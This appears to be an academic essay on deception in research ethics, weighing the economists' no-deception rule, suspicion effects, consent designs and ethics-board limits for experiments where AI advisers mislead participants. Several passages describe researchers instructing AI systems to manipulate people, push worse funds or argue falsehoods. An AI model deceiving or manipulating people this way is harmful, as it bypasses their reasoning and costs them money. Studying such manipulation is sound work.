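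Economists' exceptions to the rule suggest that, in practice, the methodological argument for it matters more than the ethical one. They publish audit studies, which test for discrimination by having research assistants pretend to shop for a car or apply for a job. The salesperson may lose time that could have gone to a real customer, which is a greater harm than most laboratory lies cause. But salespeople don't sign up for economics experiments, so lying to them doesn't damage the pool of participants. Gneezy concludes that ethics can't be the source of the current rule.

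Psychologists who defend deception often point out that participants don't seem to mind it, as a 1988 review by Christensen concluded. Some deceived participants even report enjoying their experiments more than others do. Yet in one of the surveys behind this claim, 20% of the students said they had taken part in experiments that made them feel very nervous, humiliated, very wrongly deceived or something similarly unpleasant. These findings are relevant to whether deception wrongs people, but they don't answer the economists' methodological objection, because someone can enjoy an experiment and still disbelieve the next one.

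### Who comes back after a lie?

Jamison and colleagues tested the methodological claim by deceiving some participants and inviting everyone back. They recruited 261 people, mostly students, from Berkeley's no-deception list to play a trust game. One player received $20 and could send any part of it to a partner. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. In five of the ten sessions, the partners were other participants. In the other five, participants believed they had human partners but played against a computer program that imitated human play. The researchers told these participants about the computer while they waited for their cheques.

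A few weeks later, a different researcher invited all 261 and offered an extra $10 for coming. Those who returned played a dictator game with $20, chose between pairs of gambles, and played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or take advantage of the other.

| Outcome | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Returned, all participants | 58% | 51% |
| Returned, women | 66% | 43% |
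| Returned, men | 48% | 65% |
| Amount kept in the dictator game | $14.58 | $14.92 |
| Refused to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 65% | 68% |
| Chose inconsistently between gambles | 3% | 14% |

The overall difference in return rates was not statistically significant. The figures are compatible with deception having lowered the return rate by as much as 19 percentage points or raised it by about 5. Significantly fewer deceived participants came back only among women, although Gneezy cites the study as showing this for participants overall. The result for men was weaker and in the opposite direction. After Jamison and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, only the drop among women remained significant.

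The design also has a weakness that affects all these figures. The first three sessions had to be run without deception, because the researchers needed records of human play to program the computer, so they assigned only the remaining seven at random. If the early volunteers were keener than later ones, that could account for some of the difference in return rates. The $10 bonus may have reduced that difference by bringing back people who would otherwise have stayed away.

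Deception may discourage participants from returning mainly when they are also paid badly. The researchers picked one round of the trust game at random to determine each person's pay, and the last round usually paid badly. Among people paid for an earlier round, deception made almost no difference to the return rate. Among those paid for the last round, 40% of the deceived participants came back, compared with 62% of the others. Jamison and colleagues suggest that people who had been both deceived and unlucky may have suspected the researchers of rigging the draw. The result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, AI manipulation experiments are likely to have the same problem, because they often combine a hidden aim with a disappointing payment.

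### Does suspicion change what people do?

People who have been deceived come to expect more deception. Ortmann and Hertwig reviewed decades of psychological research and found this effect in the most careful studies. In one of these, a study of 255 psychology students, a single encounter with deception was enough to produce it. Suspicion also seems to have spread as deception became common. In conformity experiments, about one participant in ten reported being suspicious until the mid-1960s, compared with 40% to 60% between 1967 and 1973.

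The true figures may be higher, because participants hide what they know. In one experiment, someone working for the researchers tipped participants off about the study. When the experimenters later asked whether they had known anything beforehand, between 30% and 80% lied, depending on the conditions. In another, participants talked while the experimenter was out of the room and worked out that the study was deceptive, but none mentioned it in the debriefing. A researcher who asks "Did you believe the money was real?" at the end of a study can't assume the answers are honest.

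It is harder to show that suspicious people act differently. Ortmann and Hertwig found 14 studies that compared suspicious and unsuspicious participants in conformity experiments. Suspicious participants conformed less in ten of them, often by a wide margin, and about as much in the other four. This is good evidence of a link, but either could cause the other. A participant who has just refused to go along with a group might explain the refusal by claiming to have seen through the experiment.

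Studies in which researchers created the suspicion themselves avoid this problem. In the eight that Ortmann and Hertwig found, people usually behaved differently if someone had revealed the true purpose of the experiment or told them that they would definitely be deceived. A vague warning that some experiments involve deception generally had no effect. Perhaps only specific suspicions matter, or most participants already assumed that some experiments involve deception.

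During a mock jury study in the 1980s, one of the six jurors had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the other five said later that they had wondered whether it was genuine. Two looked for hidden observers while they helped, and the only person who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course. This is a single incident, but it suggests that suspicion can slow people's response to a real emergency.

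The evidence that suspicion changes financial decisions is weak. In Jamison and colleagues' follow-up session, deceived participants were about as generous and cooperative as the others. They did make more inconsistent choices between gambles, switching back and forth as the riskier option steadily improved. The researchers had included the gambles as a control, expecting no difference because no partner was involved. Deceived participants may have taken the task less seriously, which would be worrying for experiments about investment. But after correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was only marginally significant, and only among women. It is also impossible to tell whether deception changed how people behaved or who came back.

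Alberti and Güth (2012), in *Studying deception without deceiving participants*, found no effect on choices. They put participants into groups of three and gave one member €15 to act as experimenter. This person ran a dictator game between the other two and had to pay each of them a €5 attendance fee from the €15. In 51 of the groups, the "experimenter" could secretly exclude the recipient and keep both that person's fee and whatever the dictator gave away. An honest "experimenter" earned €5 and a dishonest one at least €10. Of the 51, 46 chose to deceive.

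The other two players then learned that the "experimenter" had been able to cheat, and played again. Neither the amounts dictators gave nor the minimum amounts recipients said they would accept changed significantly. But this was a weak test of the economists' claim. The players didn't yet know whether the "experimenter" had actually cheated, and they knew that no cheating was possible in the second game. The person who might have deceived them was another student, so they had little reason to distrust the laboratory. The experiment provides better evidence of moral hazard, since nine out of ten people lied when lying at least doubled their pay. However, a student playing an experimenter for an hour has no professional reputation to protect.

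A more recent study, summarised in the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*, found no effect of suspicion across several tasks and groups of participants. Every overall comparison between suspicious participants and others was consistent with no difference, and a follow-up analysis rated "no effect" as more than 30 times as likely as an effect. That ratio depends on how large an effect the researchers assumed, so it is stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. The study also doesn't show whether suspicion would matter in tasks it didn't include.

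The economists' textbook argument goes further than any of these experiments. According to it, deceived participants will tell their friends, so that even people who have never met a dishonest researcher become suspicious. Ortmann and Hertwig, who support the ban, found little evidence for this. They suggest that psychologists may have avoided the problem by constantly replacing their participants. In a survey of 242 American psychology departments, 93% recruited students from introductory courses, who had had little time to hear about deception or experience it. Economists tend to invite the same people back, so they would have more to lose if they began to lie.

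### Misleading people without lying to them

Economists who defend the ban usually define deception narrowly. The economist John Hey says that not telling participants things is very different from "telling them the wrong things", and that only the latter is deception. Hersch argues that this distinction is inconsistent with the economists' own reason for the ban. Participants lose trust when they discover that a researcher misled them, and a researcher can mislead people without saying anything false.

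Hersch gives several examples from economics journals. In one, researchers studying how social status affects trading gave participants a quiz and awarded some of them a gold star and a round of applause based on their answers. Participants assumed that the stars went to the people with the most correct answers, but the researchers had added up each person's numerical answers, right or wrong, and rewarded the highest totals in some sessions and the lowest in others. Other economists have told participants that a game would last a certain number of rounds, then surprised them by starting it again. Both methods fail if participants expect them. Someone who learned how the gold stars were awarded would have as much reason to doubt the next set of instructions as someone who had been told an outright lie.

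Hersch concludes that if the argument about shared trust justifies a ban on lies, it also justifies a ban on these methods, and that an economist who finds the second ban excessive should reconsider the first. He anticipates the reply that economists have to draw the line somewhere, and that the present one may allow enough concealment for useful research while preventing enough lying to preserve trust. He doubts that the damage becomes serious just where researchers go from implying something false to saying it, but accepts that only evidence could settle the question.

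A better reply is that a ban on false statements is easier to enforce. A referee can read the instructions and check whether each sentence is true. Deciding what participants probably inferred from a gold star takes much more judgement, and Charness, Samek and van de Ven, in *What is considered deception in experimental economics* (2021), note that authors, referees and editors often disagree about such cases. This supports the rule as a practical compromise, but an experiment can follow it and still leave participants feeling tricked.

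Ortmann and Hertwig partly accept the point. They recommend that researchers also avoid violating participants' default assumptions, for example that the other people in the experiment are the ones in the room, and suggest running pilot sessions to find out what people assume. This standard is demanding for an AI manipulation experiment because most people offered an AI investment adviser probably assume it is trying to help them.

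### Online panels and the limits of honesty

The shared-resource argument was strongest when an economics laboratory had its own list of students and could build a reputation with them. Many experiments now take place online, with participants who may take part in both psychology and economics studies and often cannot tell which discipline's rules apply. An economist who tells them "we never deceive participants" is asking them to believe something that is plainly untrue of researchers in general.

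Gneezy argues that economists should keep the strict ban in physical laboratories but judge online experiments by their costs and benefits. Lying would remain forbidden online, but researchers could use some methods that mislead people without lying. Economists already publish studies that use such methods, as Hersch complains, so the change would be smaller than it sounds. Under Gneezy's rule, a researcher could keep quiet about an AI adviser's aim, but could not invent a market replay or a charity. Gneezy also passes on a suggestion for an online panel with strict honesty rules that every participant knows about, which would restore economists' separate reputation for honesty.

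Shared panels don't clearly make deception more acceptable, although one more lie may do little extra damage if participants are already suspicious. The moral hazard gets worse, because a researcher who lies to people on a large panel will rarely see the same participants again, and almost all of the harm falls on researchers in other fields. Panels also offer less of the protection that psychologists get from recruiting new students each year when panel members stay for a long time. Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiment alone gave 3,309 people firsthand experience of a researcher inventing a financial outcome. If any join another paid study, they have good reason to wonder whether its money is real.

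Maier and colleagues recruited through Prolific and promised no deception, but their results show that an honest promise may achieve little there. Only 64% of the participants with a human adviser believed they had one, and only 60% of the advisers believed they were advising a human.

Earlier deception by psychologists may have contributed to participants' doubts about the human advisers, but it probably doesn't fully explain them. Participants believed the researchers about the chatbot, so they were not rejecting everything the researchers said. People now know that a fluent stranger in a chat window could easily be a machine, so they might have doubted the human advisers even if no researcher had ever lied to them. The disbelief also seems to have had little effect on the main result. When Maier and colleagues looked only at participants who believed they had a human adviser, they still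 found no significant difference in donations.

Doubts about money could be more damaging in an experiment on financial loss, because they reduce the stakes the researcher is trying to create. Asking participants afterwards whether they believed in the payment would help a little, though some would hide their doubts. In 1964 Siegel warned researchers about a promise to pay at the end of a session, and his warning suggests a simpler precaution. A researcher can pay the endowment before the AI system starts talking, so that participants don't have to trust that they will be paid.

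## If the AI misleads the participant, has the researcher lied?

A researcher who pays the endowment in advance can still mislead participants about almost everything else. Participants in an AI manipulation experiment get information from both the researcher and the AI system. Whether the researcher has lied depends on which of them gave the false information and what it was about.

### Four layers

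A participant can have a false belief about any of four things:

- **The purpose of the study.** Participants think they are testing an investment platform, but the researchers are studying manipulation.
- **The partner.** Participants think they are chatting with a person, but it is an AI system, as in Gressel and colleagues' experiment.
- **What the AI says during the task.** The AI adviser invents a deadline for buying a fund.
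- **The payment rules.** Participants think a replay of past market data will set their bonus, but no replay takes place.

The researcher describes the study's purpose, the partner and the payment rules, so any false statement about them is the researcher's own. The AI's statements are harder to classify, because the researcher may have truthfully warned participants that it could mislead them.

Economists object most to lies about payment. Participants who discover that the "investment platform" was a cover story still lose $6 for a bad choice, so their choices still show what the adviser could talk them into giving up. If the payment rule was false, their choices never carried the loss that the researcher reports. Participants who discover this may also distrust promises about pay in studies on other topics, and almost every economics experiment relies on such a promise.

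### What researchers and participants call deception

In *What is considered deception in experimental economics*, Charness, Samek and van de Ven asked people to rate seven practices from 1 (not deceptive at all) to 7 (extremely deceptive) instead of defining deception themselves. They emailed 1,554 experimental economists around the world and analysed the answers of 756. They also surveyed 445 students from the participant lists of three economics laboratories, two in the United States and one in Britain.

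| Practice | Researchers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Not revealing that some partners are actors or computers following a script | 5.33 | 4.20 |
| Counting on participants to misread the instructions, such as "random" for a 75% chance | 4.78 | 4.30 |
| Announcing ten rounds, then adding ten more | 3.88 | 4.18 |
| Reporting the average choice of an unrepresentative sample without saying so | 3.76 | 3.86 |
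| Not telling people that they are in an experiment, and not paying them | 3.23 | 4.53 |
| Promising random partners but drawing them only from a subgroup | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Using people's answers in ways they didn't know about | 3.18 | 3.72 |

Researchers objected most to hidden scripted partners, which are the closest of the seven to an AI system with secret instructions. Students minded these less, even though their version of the question included the detail that participants were led to believe they were dealing with someone like themselves. Students were also more lenient about deception in general, rating how unethical it is at 2.75 out of 7 on average, compared with the researchers' 4.68. Part of that gap may come from the wording, and students who dislike deception may have ignored the invitation. Only 27% of the students knew that their laboratory had a rule against deception, so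 the rule can't have done much to reassure the rest.

None of the seven practices is an outright lie about pay. The closest is calling a 75% chance "random", which misleads people about the odds without stating anything plainly false. Charness and colleagues summarise two smaller surveys of students and applied economists that did ask about pay. Most respondents wanted to ban researchers from withholding promised payments, but rated false or incomplete information among the least serious practices.

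### Is silence deception?

Hey's rule is that leaving things out is not deception. Ortmann and Hertwig quote the psychologist Diana Baumrind, one of the most persistent critics of deception, who also thought that incomplete disclosure was not intentional deception. But students rated not telling people that they are in an experiment as the most deceptive practice, even though it involves no false statement. The students may partly have disliked the idea of working for nothing, but the result suggests that participants consider some omissions deceptive.

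A literally true statement can also leave a false impression. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Logg and colleagues told some participants that an "algorithm" had estimated how attractive a person was. The algorithm averaged other people's guesses. The researchers considered this a way to avoid deception, but Collins is unconvinced, because most people would imagine something more sophisticated.

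The word "adviser" has the same problem. Under Hey's rule, a researcher who says only "You will now chat with an AI adviser" hasn't deceived anyone, even if the adviser's instructions are to push the worse fund. A better test is whether the missing fact would have changed what a participant agreed to or chose. Few participants would choose differently if they knew the study's hypothesis, but nearly all would read the advice differently if they knew the adviser's aim. Keeping quiet about that aim therefore needs a justification, even if it isn't a lie.

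### An honest description and an invented replay

In the quiz experiment from the revised paper *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers were told that their partner might be an AI system and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Both statements were true and the prizes were real, so the researchers had described the study truthfully even though the AI system misled people.

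Akbulut and colleagues did nearly the opposite with the finance participants whose AI system was instructed not to deceive them. The researchers themselves made the false statements, which were about the investment platform and the market replay. By the economists' standard, this case is more serious, although the quiz takers probably heard more falsehoods.

The quiz warning was true but mild. "May or may not be helpful" also describes a partner who is trying to help but doesn't know the answer. The warning left out that, on about half the questions, the partner's task was to steer quiz takers to the wrong answer.

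### A predictor that never predicted

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) showed that a description of an AI system can cost people money even if the system does nothing. Participants were offered two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already settled when participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. The game is a version of Newcomb's problem, which has divided philosophers since the 1960s.

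No AI system predicted anything. In the first study, the "prediction" was "only Box B" for every participant, so Box B always held $3. If the researchers had fixed the other possible prediction instead, Box B would have been empty.

| Fixed answer | Pay for taking only Box B | Pay for taking both | Cost of leaving Box A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only Box B" | $3 | $4 | $1 |
| "Both boxes" | $0 | $1 | $1 |

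Among participants who believed an AI system had predicted their choice, 41% left Box A behind and lost a dollar, compared with 26% of those who thought a random picker wheel had filled Box B. In a second, larger study, the figures were about 43% and 15%.

Naito and Shirado report that the shift reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, depending on the prediction. Across the two studies, 42.9% of participants in the AI groups gave up $1, an average loss of about 43 cents per participant. That is 10.7% of the $4 they could have had if Box B was full and 42.9% of the $1 they could have had if it was empty. These figures compare them with people who always take both boxes, but about 18% of the participants without an AI predictor also left Box A. Believing in the predictor therefore cost people about 25 cents on average.

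Leaving Box A could make sense if the predictor were accurate enough. If a participant thinks the prediction will match their choice with probability *p*, whichever choice they make, they expect 3*p* dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − *p*) dollars from taking both. Taking only Box B looks better if *p* is above two-thirds. In the second study, participants put the AI system's accuracy at 62% to 63% on average, slightly below that threshold. In the first study, the fixed answer matched the choices of only 41% of the people it supposedly described.

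The researchers made a false statement about both the partner and the payment rules. They paid participants whatever the boxes held but misdescribed how the money got there. They don't seem to have regarded this as deceptive. In a later study with repeated rounds, they left out the random device partly because using it to convey a steady expectation would have required deception.

### Simulated AI

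Box B is an example of a wider practice that Collins criticises. Researchers who study how people interact with computers often write an AI system's responses by hand, because this lets them decide exactly when it makes mistakes. In a 2021 experiment on choosing low-carbohydrate ingredients, for example, the "AI" was a simulation set to be right 75% of the time. Collins points out that the results apply to real AI only if participants believed the simulation was real and it affected them as a real system would, and that researchers rarely test this.

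He also objects to false claims about real systems. In a 2022 study of over-reliance on AI advice, Rastogi and colleagues told participants that a model was 85% accurate and picked practice examples to match. The advice they then received was right 58.3% of the time. The researchers treated reliance on this advice as a bias, but Collins argues that participants had been given good reason to trust it. The same mistake could ruin a study of financial manipulation. If a researcher vouches for a bad adviser and participants lose money, the loss may reflect their trust in the researcher rather than the AI's ability to manipulate them.

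Collins says he has no firm view on some of these practices, and his criticism applies only partly to the box experiment. Naito and Shirado wanted to know how people behave when they believe an AI system has predicted their choice, which required the belief more than a working predictor. But they could have created that belief honestly. They never told participants how accurate the predictor was, so even a poor model guessing from a few survey answers would have made their description true. They would have lost control over what was in Box B, but giving up Box A costs $1 whatever Box B contains, and only the study with repeated rounds needed a fixed answer.

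### Are the AI's lies part of the game?

Nobody blames a casino when poker players bluff, because the rules allow bluffing and everyone at the table knows it. The casino would be dishonest if it lied about what the chips were worth. By analogy, if a researcher discloses that an AI system may mislead participants and tells the truth about the money, the AI's lies are a legitimate part of the experiment.

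The poker analogy works only if participants know that their partner may try to fool them. Poker players know that their opponents profit from fooling them, but the quiz takers knew only that their partner might be unhelpful. Telling them "On some questions, your partner will try to lead you to the wrong answer" would have put them in the same or nearly the same position as a poker player, though few people have much practice against a skilled AI persuader.

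One objection is that a poker opponent decides when to bluff, while an AI system follows instructions that the researcher wrote. In one version of the box experiment, participants first answered eight rounds of personal questions from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers had instructed it to make participants feel "predicted" and to end by claiming to know what they would do next. That chatbot was much more like an actor reading the researchers' lines than an independent player, and the surveyed economists disliked the use of hidden actors most.

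But a researcher who writes the AI's lines isn't always lying. A chess program can set traps without making its programmer dishonest, because nobody takes its moves as assurances from the programmer. It depends on whether participants could reasonably take the AI's words as the researcher's. Participants who have been told that the AI is an adversary can treat its claim that a fund has beaten the market for ten years as a sales pitch. But if it says "you can't lose more than a dollar in this study", they will probably take that as a rule of the study. A careful researcher would therefore state the payment rules outside the chat, say that only those rules are guaranteed to be true, and instruct the AI not to discuss them.

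With those precautions, the researcher has not lied. But even with a truthful warning, they are still responsible for the manipulation, because they instructed the AI system to bypass participants' reasoning.

The warning may also weaken the effect the researcher wants to measure. Everyone with a partner in the quiz experiment received the same warning, so nobody knows how much difference it made. The AI system still misled many quiz takers, but Liu and colleagues found that compliance with its false arguments fell by about 1.6 points per question. Compliance did not fall significantly when the AI system argued for the right answer.

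Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while the AI system argued against it. After this happened, overall compliance with the AI system dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance didn't drop in this way among quiz takers with human partners, so the drop probably isn't just because better-informed people are harder to persuade. If people discount an AI system once they catch it misleading them, a frank warning could make them discount it from the first question.

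In psychology experiments, vague warnings about deception have generally had little effect on behaviour, while specific ones have usually changed it. This makes it hard for researchers to choose a warning, because one that doesn't affect the results may not have told participants much. Researchers could measure the problem by randomly giving some participants a vague warning and others a specific one, then comparing how much money each group loses.

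### One real task among many

Bardsley's *Control Without Deception* (2000) presents his "conditional information lottery", a method that mixes real and fictitious situations without lying to participants. In the survey, researchers suggested it more often than any other alternative to hidden scripted partners.

Bardsley and Sausgruber, in *Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society*, used it to study whether people copy each other's generosity. Each participant received ten tokens worth €0.70 each and could keep them or put them into a fund that the researchers tripled and shared equally among six people. The researchers wanted to see how people responded to unusual situations, for example when their own group gave almost everything and another group almost nothing. Such situations rarely arise naturally, so they proceeded as follows:

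1. They told participants that they would face several situations, of which only one was real, and demonstrated the idea with three offers of money, only one of them genuine.
2. They gave each participant 13 tasks. In 12 of them, the researchers had made up the other people's contributions. In the real one, the contributions were genuine.
3. Participants made a decision in every task without knowing which was real.
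4. The researchers paid them according to the real task alone.

Participants do best by choosing in each task as if the information were accurate, because their choice affects their pay only if the task is real, and in that case everything they have read about it is true. The method seems to work reasonably well. Bardsley obtained results similar to those of an earlier experiment in which researchers lied to participants about what others gave.

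A researcher could set up six investment decisions, each with a different AI adviser described as trying to help. The researcher would explain that in one of the six, everything in the description is true and the choice affects pay, while the other descriptions contain invented information. The adviser would try to help in the real task and push the worse fund in the other five. Participants would have a financial reason to treat each description as true, and the researcher could count how often they followed bad advice.

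This design shows whether people would make a costly choice, but it can't produce a real loss from manipulation, because the adviser is manipulative only in tasks that don't count. It also fails if participants can tell which tasks count. An obviously fake deadline would reveal that a task was fictional, and participants could then stop caring about it. Other participants might not follow the reasoning, and might distrust every adviser after hearing that most of the descriptions contain invented information.

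Having several tasks also reduces the stakes. With 13 equally likely tasks, a $6 mistake has an expected cost of only 46 cents, and with six tasks it is $1. People may also behave differently as the tasks go on. Bardsley and Sausgruber found that contributions tended to fall over the session, although participants could not learn about the others from one task to the next.

### Agreeing to be deceived

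In authorised deception, participants agree in advance to let the researcher withhold or misdescribe some details. US regulations allow such agreements in some low-risk research. Unlike the quiz warning, this agreement covers the researcher's own false statements as well as the AI system's.

In the $10 study, the researcher could tell participants on the consent page that they will receive $10, that their choices may cost them up to $6 of it, and that these payment terms are accurate. The researcher would also tell them that other information, including the study's purpose and what the AI adviser says, may be false, and that everything will be explained at the end. Those who agree would then interact with an adviser that has a cover story and a hidden aim. Afterwards, the researcher would reveal both and let participants withdraw their data.

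Unlike the conditional information lottery, this design lets manipulation cause a real loss from the endowment. The guarantee about payment is essential because if the researcher wrote only that "some details" may be false, participants could reasonably wonder whether the $6 was one of them. The researcher would then have created the doubt that economists fear.

Participants still can't agree to the particular lie, because knowing it would spoil the study. Someone might accept a false cover story but object to an adviser that exploits their fear of poverty. The consent page can partly address this by naming the kinds of tactics the adviser may use, but each added detail makes the adviser easier to resist.

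Some people will refuse to take part. If they are the most suspicious people, the study will overestimate how easily an AI system can manipulate the general public. If they have been cheated before, the study may miss some of the people who are easiest to manipulate. The researcher can report how many refused, but can't know how much money the adviser would have cost them.

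## What financial losses will an ethics board allow?

An American ethics board can approve a study in which participants lose their own money, and federal rules set no limit on the amount. The rules are much stricter about hiding things from participants, so a board is far less likely to approve a loss if the researcher conceals the manipulation that causes it.

Most of these rules are in the Common Rule, a regulation shared by many US government agencies (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). Suppose a researcher proposes a study in which participants bring $50 of their own money and ask an AI adviser about two funds. The adviser secretly tries to talk them into the worse fund, which will cost them $6.

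### A $6 loss under the Common Rule

The easiest route would be an exemption. The Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree to them in advance, subject to some conditions about confidentiality. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, and the researcher must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. One of the official examples is having people divide "a nominal amount of received cash" with someone else. That example fits a small endowment but not $50 of a participant's own money. Even losing $6 isn't strictly harmless, and people may well be embarrassed to learn that a chatbot fooled them.

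An exempt study can use deception only if participants authorise it in advance. The rule covers deception about the "nature or purposes of the research" and doesn't mention payment, so it applies more clearly to a false cover story than to false information about how participants' pay is calculated.

Some AI persuasion studies have needed little or no formal review. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's ethics committee judged the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) exempt, although the AI system argued for false claims. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that the study might contain inaccurate information. Participants to whom the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory also completed a corrective debriefing before leaving.

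In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an AI agent had a hidden incentive. A board approved the study, and the researchers treated the concealment as authorised deception. Their ethics statement describes consent to the procedures and a full debriefing, but doesn't mention warning participants in advance that something would be hidden. Without such a warning, the concealment would not meet the federal definition of authorised deception. Both projects measured changes in belief, so they offer little guidance on taking people's money.

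The $6 study would therefore need ordinary review, and the board would have to decide whether it involves more than minimal risk. Research is minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the expected harm are no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. People often waste $6 on a bad lunch, so the magnitude looks ordinary, but the probability looks less so. If the adviser succeeds with 60% of participants, each faces a 60% chance of being tricked out of money, which few people face on a normal day. The definition also leaves open whose daily life counts. For somebody whose account is nearly empty, losing $6 could lead to a much larger overdraft fee. A board could reasonably decide either way, though it would probably be more comfortable if the researcher excluded people in financial difficulty.

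A board can approve research that poses more than minimal risk if the risks, including economic ones, are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the research may produce. The board should not count the long-range effects of applying the findings as risks, so it shouldn't reject a manipulation study merely because scammers might learn from the published results.

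The researcher must also use procedures that don't expose participants to unnecessary risk. This is probably the hardest requirement for the $6 study to meet. The board will want to know why the researcher can't give participants $50 and take the loss from that. Unless the researcher has evidence that people would treat their own money differently, and that the difference matters to the research question, the out-of-pocket loss is an unnecessary risk.

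The consent form must describe the foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, any additional costs to participants. It must also state that they can leave at any time without penalty. That right is awkward to apply to a financial loss. If leaving cancels the loss, participants who become suspicious can quit to get their $6 back, and the study will understate the losses the adviser would otherwise have caused. If leaving doesn't cancel it, people may feel they have to stay to win their money back. The researcher would have to decide before the study whether leaving cancels the loss, and explain this on the form.

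To hide the adviser's aim, the researcher would need the board to alter the usual consent requirements. The board can do this only if:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researcher could not practicably carry it out without the alteration;
- the alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
- participants receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

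A further condition applies to research that uses identifiable private information.

Even then, the board can't remove the general requirement to tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. An alteration can leave out the study's exact purpose, but almost anyone deciding whether to risk $50 would want to know that the adviser is working against them. The board could avoid this requirement by waiving consent altogether under the same conditions, but it would have to find that taking people's money without their informed consent did not adversely affect their rights, which is hard to imagine.

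### What universities and laboratories add

Universities often add their own restrictions. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* prohibits deception that increases the risks beyond what participants would have accepted if fully informed. A researcher could check this by describing the whole study, including the adviser's aim and the likely losses, to a separate group of people and asking whether they would take part. If most refused, the concealment would be getting people to accept a risk they would otherwise reject. Agreement from most of the group would strengthen the researcher's case, although other people's willingness is not a participant's own consent.

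Chapman University's *Research Involving Deception or Incomplete Disclosure* gives the example of researchers who promise students $100 for joining a study but never intend to pay them. The false promise makes the study more attractive, so it can unduly influence students' decision to take part. The invented market replay in Google DeepMind's finance experiment was less serious in this respect. Participants heard about it only near the end, so it could not have drawn them into the study.

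Two other institutions restrict the use of participants' own money. Colorado College's *Guidance for Incentive Payments for Research or Survey Participants* forbids researchers from requiring people to spend their own money to receive an incentive. The University of Oregon's *Guidance on Compensation* bars researchers from asking participants to buy a ticket or contribute anything of economic value to enter a prize drawing. Both rules concern rewards for taking part, not losses within an experiment, but a study in which people stake $50 for a chance of winning more comes close to breaking them and could also raise questions under state gambling laws.

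Boards have few precedents for charging participants in behavioural research. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US Department of Health and Human Services, limited its recommendations on charging participants to medical trials because it knew of no social or behavioural studies that charged them.

Economics laboratories mostly prevent participants from ending an experiment with negative earnings. The standard terms at UC Irvine's Experimental Social Science Laboratory assume that participants face no anticipated risks or costs. NYU Shanghai's *General Policies* guarantee anyone who completes an experiment at least 30 yuan for every 90 minutes, even if their pay depends on their choices. A researcher there could let participants lose an entire endowment, but not the minimum payment.

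Luiss' *Code of Ethics*, which governs an economics laboratory in Rome, has no rule about losses but forbids experimenters from "fraudulently or deceptively" reducing anyone's payment. An AI adviser that lies to get a participant into a worse fund arguably does this on the experimenter's behalf. A researcher could reply that participants were told the true payment rules and warned that the adviser might mislead them, but this defence would be weak without the warning.

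Researchers often won't find a set amount that participants are allowed to lose. For example, the LSE (2022) guidance on paying participants explicitly excludes incentives that are part of an experiment.

### When the endowment is the temptation

If a board won't allow participants to risk their own money, the researcher can give them a larger endowment to lose. But an excessive reward can be an undue influence. UC Berkeley's *CPHS Guidelines* (2017) gives the example of offering a month's salary for one day of testing a drug with potentially serious side effects, which people might accept against their better judgement because the money is so good.

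An endowment that prevents out-of-pocket losses can attract the people who would find a loss hardest to bear. If a study advertises a $600 endowment and lets an AI adviser talk participants out of up to $500, the worst-off participant still leaves with $100, which is generous for an hour's work. But the advertisement will appeal most to people who badly need $600, and some may have promised the money to a landlord before the session starts.

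The Common Rule requires researchers to minimise the possibility of undue influence, but does not give a maximum payment. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi tells its researchers that there is no set number for how much compensation is too much. Colorado College caps compensation at $100 per person, with $5 to $10 as the standard, so any loss taken from an incentive there could not exceed $100.

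Australia's National Statement, as quoted by Curtin University (2021), is stricter about the principle. It calls payment that is disproportionate to participants' time, or any other inducement likely to encourage them to take risks, "ethically unacceptable". Read literally, this would rule out many investment experiments, because researchers give participants an endowment so that they can take risks with it. The rule presumably concerns the risks of joining a study, not the risks of choosing a fund during it. In an AI manipulation experiment, the two are hard to separate because choosing the wrong fund is the main financial risk of joining.

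Some researchers think boards worry too much about high pay. In 2013, Klitzman and, separately, Largent and colleagues reported that American board members often equate undue influence with coercion. Coercion involves a threat, so refusing leaves a person worse off, but somebody who turns down a $600 study is no worse off than before the offer. A UK ethics advisory panel, writing in the Health Research Authority's *Payments and Incentives in Research*, expresses some sympathy for the view that forbidding payment for risk is unduly paternalistic unless there is evidence that the payment would compromise valid consent.

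The critics have a strong case when participants understand the risk. A person who accepts a 10% chance of losing $20 in return for a certain $15 has made a sensible decision, and raising the $15 to $50 only makes it better. The argument is weaker for manipulation studies, because people may join mistakenly believing they would see through a dishonest adviser. Telling them how much previous participants lost might correct that mistake, but cutting their pay wouldn't.

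### Is causing real harm ever defensible?

Akbulut and colleagues avoid these difficulties by ruling out real harm. They also have a scientific reason for measuring smaller effects, because a harm too slight to matter much to one person could be serious across a society. They therefore treat low-level apparent harm as an indicator of that larger risk.

Their position can't be quite as absolute as it sounds. By their own definition, manipulation always causes process harm, yet they told the AI system to manipulate roughly a third of their participants. In the public policy experiment, 30% of its responses to people in this group contained at least one manipulative tactic. So "real harm" must mean a harmful outcome, such as losing money. But somebody who thinks manipulation itself wrongs people might consider a disclosed $6 loss the lesser harm.

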